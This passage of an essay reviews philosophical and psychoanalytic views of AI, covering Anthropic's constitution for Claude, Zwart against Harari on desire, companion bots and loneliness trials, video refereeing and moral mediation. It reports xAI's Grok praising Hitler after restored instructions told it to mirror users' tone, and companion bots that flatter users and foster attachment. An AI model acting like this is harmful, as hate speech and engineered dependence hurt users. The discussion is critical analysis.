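Jorion quotes the computer scientist Stephen Wolfram, who suggested in 2017 that people might have to write a constitution for AIs in a symbolic language that machines could execute. Anthropic has since written a constitution in ordinary English for its AI model Claude. In *Claude's Constitution*, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) generally prefer good judgement to strict rules, because rules can fail in situations nobody foresaw. They also think that training on a narrow rule can affect a model's whole character. If Claude learned always to recommend professional help, even when this would not benefit the person, it might come to see itself as something that cares more about protecting itself than about the person it is talking to.

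Anthropic uses the document to produce training data and to rank Claude's answers, as Azar (2026) reported in *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution*. This is a form of character training, which aims to shape a model's general traits more than its particular answers. *Open Character Training* (2025) also uses written principles to shape the personas of other AI assistants.

Jorion would recognise much of this. In *Can AI Have a Moral Compass?*, Amanda Askell, the constitution's main author, told Valentine (2026) that people should teach models to be good the way they teach one another. She explains Claude's traits by its training, as one might explain a person's traits by their childhood, and has worried that Claude will become "a troublesome teenager". But Claude has none of the bodily drives that Jorion starts from. It learned its concepts from human text, and the constitution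 works more like a Super-Ego that gives reasons. If that is enough to produce decent behaviour, Jorion's simulated hunger and libido are unnecessary.

The two approaches also differ over what to do when an upbringing fails. Askell and colleagues admit that training is imperfect and could give Claude harmful values. So for now they want Claude to place a higher priority on not undermining human oversight than on its other ethical principles, even when it is confident that it is right. Jorion's design has no equivalent. But Anthropic decides whom to consult, so the problem of the parents remains. Askell hopes to include the main religious and political traditions in the United States and then in other countries, and is sure that the company is still missing something.

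A critic in Lawfare objects that comparing this work to raising a child distorts the nature of a model as much as it clarifies it. The comparison is certainly weak in one respect that matters to Jorion, because a child brings its character into every conversation, while a developer can change a chatbot's behaviour overnight by editing its instructions.

That happened in July 2025 to Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reports xAI's explanation. An update had restored old instructions to reflect the tone of the posts Grok was answering and not to be afraid of offending "politically correct" people. As a result, Grok ignored its "core values" and amplified hate speech already in the conversation. The update was live for 16 hours, as long as Tay had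 lasted.

Grok echoed its users as Tay had, even though it had been through far more training, and a few sentences of instructions were enough to override that training. Musk put some of the blame on the training itself. In a post quoted in Maginative's *Elon Musk's xAI apologizes for Grok's antisemitic rants that praised Hitler* (2025), he wrote that he had spent hours trying to fix Grok through its instructions, but there was "too much garbage" in the underlying model. There is better evidence that the instructions were to blame, because xAI ran experiments to find the lines responsible. Still, an instruction to match an extremist's tone can produce praise of Hitler only if the model has learned how to write it. Jorion is right that a final layer of rules cannot replace a good upbringing, but Grok's case suggests that bad rules may override what a model learned in training.

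### Zwart's case against Harari

Zwart would say that Jorion has modelled needs rather than desire. Zwart starts from the idea that people are poorly fitted to the world. Babies are born helpless, and adults have neither fur nor claws, so people protect themselves with tools, language and institutions. This artificial environment, Lacan's symbolic order, meets many of their needs. But it also creates expectations they cannot live up to, which adds to their feeling that something is missing. Desire in Lacan's sense arises from this lack, and no object satisfies it.

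In his 1969–1970 seminar, Lacan discussed electronic gadgets as an example. People long for the latest device but are soon dissatisfied with it. Zwart adds that the device also collects data about them and prompts them to work harder and enjoy life more.

His opponent is the historian Yuval Noah Harari, whose bestseller *Homo Deus* describes all organisms as algorithms, or sets of steps for making calculations and reaching decisions. For Harari, even desires are "highly refined algorithms". He thinks people stay unhappy as they grow richer because their biochemistry always makes them want more, and that the only solution would be to re-engineer it. He expects machines without consciousness to outperform and replace people soon.

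Zwart accepts part of this. Lacan drew on cybernetics and thought that the unconscious has the structure of a language, so Zwart allows that it is "to some extent" a collection of algorithms. He makes an exception for desire, and his argument has roughly four steps:

1. What Freud called the pleasure principle resembles an algorithm that maximises satisfaction.
2. People remain discontented even when a civilisation meets their biological needs, so something in them goes beyond the pleasure principle.
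3. All the algorithms that civilisations have produced prove dysfunctional in the end. The Chinese empire and the Catholic Church were in permanent crisis, and the internet has increased polarisation.
4. Desire is a sign of this disruption. It is therefore neither an algorithm nor a bug that engineers could remove.

The third step depends on a very broad use of the word "algorithm", which Zwart takes from Harari. Euclid's method for finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers is an algorithm in the ordinary sense, and it has worked for more than two thousand years. The Catholic Church has had many crises, but it is an institution full of people who disagree, so we can learn little about such algorithms from its crises. The words "in the end" also make the claim impossible to refute, because Zwart can always say that a working system's crisis has yet to come.

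Even if all algorithms did fail, it would not follow that desire cannot be computed. A program that fails is still a program, and a very simple one can be impossible to satisfy. Let h be what someone has and w what she wants, and suppose that she always wants one unit more:

w = h + 1

If she has 5, she wants 6, and once she has 6, she wants 7. Her satisfaction, h − w, is always −1. Jorion's version of hunger differs because the same meal relieves it every day, but an engineer could turn one into the other by changing a line of code. Persistent discontent therefore doesn't show that desire is beyond computation. To show that, Zwart would need something like Alan Turing's 1936 proof that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether it will ever stop.

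Zwart might answer that desire is the gap between what a person is and what the world demands of her, rather than a process inside her. That would explain why he can call the unconscious partly algorithmic and still exempt desire. But a gap between two things can be calculated if both of them can. A thermostat measures the difference between its setting and the temperature of the room, even though that difference is not inside the thermostat.

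His claim that desire exceeds any logic of optimisation holds up better. In the example, nothing anyone gives the woman will raise her satisfaction above −1, so a machine that tries to maximise it will work forever without result. Desire may still be an algorithm, as Harari thinks, but the example counts against his hope that better technology could satisfy it. Harari could still propose rewriting the rule, and Zwart's objection would then have to be a moral one about whether people without such desire would be better off.

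### If desire has no final object

Most preference learning assumes that people's choices are evidence, however unreliable, of what they value. Suppose a woman asks an AI system to improve a photograph of herself, and asks again after each new version. After twenty versions, the system could infer that she cares a great deal about the picture or that its edits were poor, and either would give it a reason to continue. If Zwart is right, it is also possible that no version will ever satisfy her, in which case each further edit adds to her dissatisfaction instead of ending it.

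Askell and colleagues already ask Claude to look beyond a user's immediate desires to her final goals and long-term wellbeing. This would help if she wanted the photograph for a job application, because the system could tell her that the third version was good enough. But a Lacanian would doubt that every request has a final goal behind it. That doubt is reasonable for beauty, status or love, but much less so for ordinary tasks, since someone who wants a program to run is usually content when it does.

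Psychologists have a less dramatic explanation for the woman's behaviour: people get used to improvements and then judge by a higher standard. Zwart gives no way to distinguish this from Lacanian desire. The difference may not matter much to a designer, since in either case a system should not treat repeated requests as proof that it is making someone better off.

Zwart's own advice is about institutions. He thinks the Chinese empire and the Catholic Church lasted so long partly because they left room for poetry, art and architecture, where people could express desires that no administration could fulfil. An AI system that followed this example would sometimes not try to fulfil a person's wish.

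The idea could even support human control. In Russell's scheme, a machine has a reason to accept correction as long as it is unsure what its owner wants. A machine that expected its owner's wants to keep changing would never become certain, so it would always have some reason to ask her. But if Lacan was right about how badly people misjudge what would satisfy them, the machine may learn little from her answer.

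## How AI changes its users: companions, football referees and moral mediation

Russell warned that machines change what people want. The last three chapters of Possati's volume, by Kerrin Jacobs, André Nusselder and Roberto Redaelli, are about such effects.

### Jacobs on loneliness

Jacobs, a philosopher at Hokkaido University in Japan, concludes that loneliness depends on how people perceive their relationships, since they can be alone without feeling lonely and feel lonely in company. She thinks lonely people lack recognition, an idea she develops by drawing on the social philosopher Axel Honneth. To recognise someone in this sense is to include them as a partner in working out what a situation means. She thinks such recognition comes before any other knowledge. Babies imitate adults, pick up their moods and look at things with them, and the brain systems for understanding other people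 mature only through such exchanges.

Jacobs argues that a companion bot cannot recognise anyone, because it only displays emotion and, unlike a person, does not strive for things and cannot suffer in its relationships. Her examples include Replika; a hologram of the virtual character Hatsune Miku, whom a Japanese man married; and Harmony, a robot doll whose buyers can choose how moody it is. All of them are constantly available, and she remarks that expecting this of a human being would mean treating that person as a thing.

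Jacobs's most specific argument is that companion bots can reinforce lonely people's biases. Lonely people tend to dwell on rejection, trust others less and approach them defensively, which makes further rejection more likely. A bot designed to please repeats their view of themselves back to them, whereas a friend might contradict it. She calls this an "echo chamber". The bot can relieve sadness and boredom, but users may withdraw further from other people and even forget that they are still lonely.

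Jacobs describes this forgetting as a failure of what Freud called reality testing, the ability to tell thoughts and wishes from the outside world. Like Possati, she regards the bot as an object of projection. But she takes the idea of a vicious circle of rejection from psychological research on loneliness, and her argument about the echo chamber would work without Freud.

Jacobs allows that a bot may help for a while. It could be like one of Winnicott's transitional objects, such as a teddy bear, which a child has to leave behind to mature but can remember fondly. But people need other people to get over their loneliness, and she recommends therapy that helps them build social networks. One sentence in her conclusion suggests that bots can satisfy the need for recognition, but it contradicts the rest of the chapter and is probably missing a "not". *Digital loneliness* (Jacobs, 2024) returns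 to the question of how AI companions change recognition.

### What a trial can test

Jacobs uses "loneliness" in two ways. She defines it as a subjective feeling, and alienation as its counterpart in a person's relations with others. But she also speaks of someone forgetting that he is lonely, which is possible only if loneliness is more than a feeling. Her claim would be clearer if she said that a bot may relieve loneliness but leaves alienation unchanged.

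Suppose a man writes to a pen friend for a year, feels much less lonely, and then learns that a program wrote all the replies. A questionnaire would have recorded a real improvement. Jacobs could still say that nobody had recognised him, and a questionnaire result would not refute her, because her claim is about what recognition is. To dispute it, a philosopher would have to argue that the right kind of reply is enough for recognition, whoever or whatever produces it.

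Researchers can test whether AI companions reduce loneliness, whether users see less of other people, and whether users can later give up the bot. Three randomised trials are relevant. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang et al., 2025) compared chatbots that used text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) compared Replika with word games. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson et al., 2025) varied how strongly a chatbot sought a relationship with its user.

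| Trial | People | Duration | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fang and colleagues | 981 | 4 weeks | Voice chatbots at first seemed better than text against loneliness, but the advantage shrank with heavy use |
| Guingrich and Graziano | 183 | 3 weeks | No overall effect on loneliness or human relationships |
| Kirk and colleagues | 2,028 | 4 weeks, 5 to 10 minutes each weekday | No discernible benefit to psychosocial health |

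Other evidence is more favourable to companions. Replika's chief executive and investors say the app makes lonely users less lonely, and Kirk and colleagues cite earlier work reporting that AI improves mood, reduces loneliness and even eases suicidal thoughts. The trials do not rule out these benefits, because a conversation can cheer someone up for an evening without making them less lonely a month later. Such short-term relief would fit Jacobs's view that bots ease the symptoms.

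Fang and colleagues compared chatbots with one another, so the advantage they found for voice does not show that talking to a chatbot is better than not talking to one. Guingrich and Graziano included word games as a comparison without AI. They found neither the cure that Jacobs rules out nor the withdrawal from other people that she fears. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), which summarises the trial, adds that the word games were more habit-forming than the companion.

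Still, 183 people is a small sample. With about 90 in each group, a simple comparison would often miss an effect smaller than 0.4 standard deviations. Kirk and colleagues' sample was much larger and representative of British adults, so it included many people who were not especially lonely, and the average effect could hide a benefit to those who were.

### Why surveys cannot settle it

Fang and colleagues also found that people who used their chatbot more each day were lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable. But the participants chose how much to use it, so this finding is only a correlation.

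The same problem affects a much larger survey by Gallup, which Gault (2026) reported in *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions*. Gallup questioned more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. A third had used AI as a companion, and those who used it as a friend reported more loneliness. Gallup's researchers warned that they could not tell whether loneliness leads young people to AI, whether AI affects their social lives, or whether something else explains the link.

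A correlation like this could appear even if AI friends made people less lonely. Take 1,000 young people, 300 of them lonely, and suppose that half of the lonely ones and a fifth of the others start using an AI friend. That makes 290 users, of whom 150 are lonely. Now suppose that the AI cures 30 of them and makes nobody lonelier:

| Group | People | Still lonely | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use an AI friend | 290 | 120 | 41% |
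| Do not | 710 | 150 | 21% |

A survey would find the users twice as lonely as everyone else, although the only effect of the AI was to help.

*Living with AI Companions* (2026) comes closer to Jacobs's argument. It finds that sustained AI companionship predicts less contact with people and, through that, lower well-being. Bots may be drawing users away from others, but someone whose friends have moved away could also see fewer people, feel worse and spend more time with a bot. Gault notes that about 93% of the young people in the Gallup survey had at least one strong friendship in person, so most of those with AI companions must have had human friends as well.

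### Liking it less and wanting it more

Kirk and colleagues avoided this problem by randomly assigning each participant a chatbot with one of five levels of warmth. They set the level with a "steering vector", a pattern that researchers add to a language model's internal activity to change its behaviour. Adding the pattern made the model friendlier and more likely to talk about itself, and subtracting it made the model cold and formal.

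In the first session, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session the gap had shrunk to 4 points. Yet participants grew more attached. Their sadness when conversations ended rose by about 2 points a week across all versions, and faster with the warm ones. People who had talked to warm versions also became more inclined to seek AI companionship. Psychologists call this a separation of "liking" from "wanting", and in severe cases it can lead to addiction.

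The results partly support Jacobs. Participants felt better understood by the warm versions, which is the closest the trial came to measuring recognition, but this feeling weakened from week to week, and fastest with the warm versions. The results fit her teddy bear comparison less well. A transitional object should become easier to give up, but these participants grew sadder about parting from the AI even as they enjoyed it less. Most of the increase in sadness came in the last week, when they were about to lose daily access. However, the trial lasted only four weeks, and a child may need years to outgrow a teddy bear.

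This is also better evidence for Russell's point about preferences than anything in Possati's introduction, because people were randomly assigned to the different versions. Developers usually rely on people's reactions to short, isolated conversations to train AI. Kirk and colleagues conclude that these reactions overestimate how much people will approve of a friendly model in the long run. They also tested 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 and found that relationship-seeking had risen by almost one point a year on a ten-point scale.

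### Nusselder on fairness and self-restraint

Nusselder, a Dutch philosopher, counts the penalty that Germany won against the Netherlands in the 1974 World Cup final among the traumas of his life. Since 2018 the laws of football have allowed a video assistant referee (VAR), who can check goals, penalties, direct red cards and cases of mistaken identity. According to figures Nusselder cites from Spitz and colleagues, VAR raised the accuracy of decisions from 92.1% to 98.3%. That would eliminate nearly four in five errors, but the improvement came from people looking at video rather than from AI.

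FIFA has since tested AI that tracks players' limbs to help detect offside positions. Nusselder thinks AI is well suited to measuring where a player is, but much less suited to judging whether a foul was deliberate or whether a player in an offside position affected the game.

Nusselder turns to the sociologist Norbert Elias, who studied how European manners changed from the Middle Ages onwards, to explain the effect on people. Elias argued that as people came to depend on a growing number of others, they had to control their impulses more strictly. Medieval diners were allowed to spit under the table, though not over it. From the sixteenth century people found this increasingly distasteful. Nusselder attributes the change to people living and working more closely together. Elias used Freud's Super-Ego to describe how people turn outside pressure into self-control, but criticised Freud for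 treating the drives as the same in every period.

Nusselder thinks video review continues this process. Fans have to hold back their joy until the VAR has checked a goal. Referees apply the rules more strictly because their superiors can review every decision. Rough 1970s stars like Johan Neeskens and Willem van Hanegem would struggle today. Football becomes fairer but risks becoming "passionless".

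There is little evidence for this psychological half of the argument. Nusselder does not measure how the feelings or self-control of fans, referees or players have changed. Apart from Elias, he relies mainly on two publications from 2021. Tamir and Bar-Eli wrote that VAR requires people to internalise a new moral standard, but this does not show that they have. Aarnink argued that strict video review encourages players to provoke penalties and cards, for instance by exaggerating a fall. Nusselder sees this as a new form of foresight. But if both holding back and screaming at the slightest touch count as self-control, it is hard to say what behaviour would contradict his theory.

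A simpler explanation for the fans' hesitation is that they do not yet know whether the goal will stand. If so, a system that decided instantly would let them cheer at once, and their restraint would be a result of slow reviews rather than of fairer refereeing. Nusselder expects AI to shorten the delay. To test his idea that supporters have internalised the restraint, researchers could film the same supporters at matches with and without VAR. If he is right, they should still hesitate when nobody will check the goal.

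Nusselder's case is relevant to the control problem, although he does not discuss it. The referee on the pitch always makes the final decision and can reject the VAR's advice. Yet television viewers see every mistake in replays, and a referee who wants promotion has to show that he is strict. People can thus keep formal control over a system while having good reasons not to exercise that control.

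### Redaelli on moral mediation

Redaelli's approach is postphenomenology, which studies how technologies shape people's relation to the world. He does not use psychoanalysis. He takes his main idea from the Dutch philosopher Peter-Paul Verbeek and argues against the view that technologies are neutral tools. Joseph Pitt defends this view. He accepts the slogan "guns don't kill people, people kill people" and asks where in an object its values are supposed to be.

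Redaelli replies, following the philosopher Don Ihde, that a person with a gun is in a different situation from a person without one, because others become potential targets. The gun makes some actions easier and brings them to mind, even though it has no intentions. Verbeek calls this influence the gun's "directedness". A moral mediator is a technology that helps shape, in this way, what people do and how they judge it.

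Redaelli's second example is weaker. Langdon Winner claimed that the planner Robert Moses made the bridges over roads to Long Island too low for buses in order to keep poor and Black people away from the beaches. Redaelli tells the story as fact and mentions only in a footnote that Woolgar and Cooper challenged it in 1999.

Redaelli sees in AI what Verbeek called "composite intentionality", in which a person's aim combines with the directedness of a technology. His example is Midjourney, a program that makes images from short descriptions. A user types a few words, looks at the images, changes the words and tries again. The final picture depends on what she asked for, but she could not have foreseen it, so Redaelli concludes that it cannot be reduced to her intention. It cannot be reduced to the programmers' intentions either, because they cannot predict everything the system does. Redaelli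 criticises the philosopher Deborah Johnson, who regards computers as extensions of the people who design and use them. She thinks these people are simply taking a risk if they cannot foresee the results.

However, a program can be unpredictable without having a direction of its own. Nobody can predict the throw of a fair die, but the die does not push its user towards any number. A program has a direction of its own only if it adds something consistently. Suppose a user asks for pictures of a doctor without mentioning sex, and 19 out of 20 show a man. The programmers may not have intended this, and it could influence whom the user imagines as a doctor. Developers can measure and correct such a tendency whether or not they accept Redaelli's theory of intentionality.

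Johnson's view has the advantage of making clear who is responsible. Redaelli begins by asking who will answer for the damage that self-driving cars cause, but he does not explain how the human and technical parts of a composite agent would share the blame.

His idea of mediation still helps describe the trial by Kirk and colleagues. They varied a chatbot's directedness and measured the effect on its users, who came to see the warmer versions more as a friend and less as a tool. The researchers chose the chatbot's directedness for its users, as a company that sells AI companions does for its customers.
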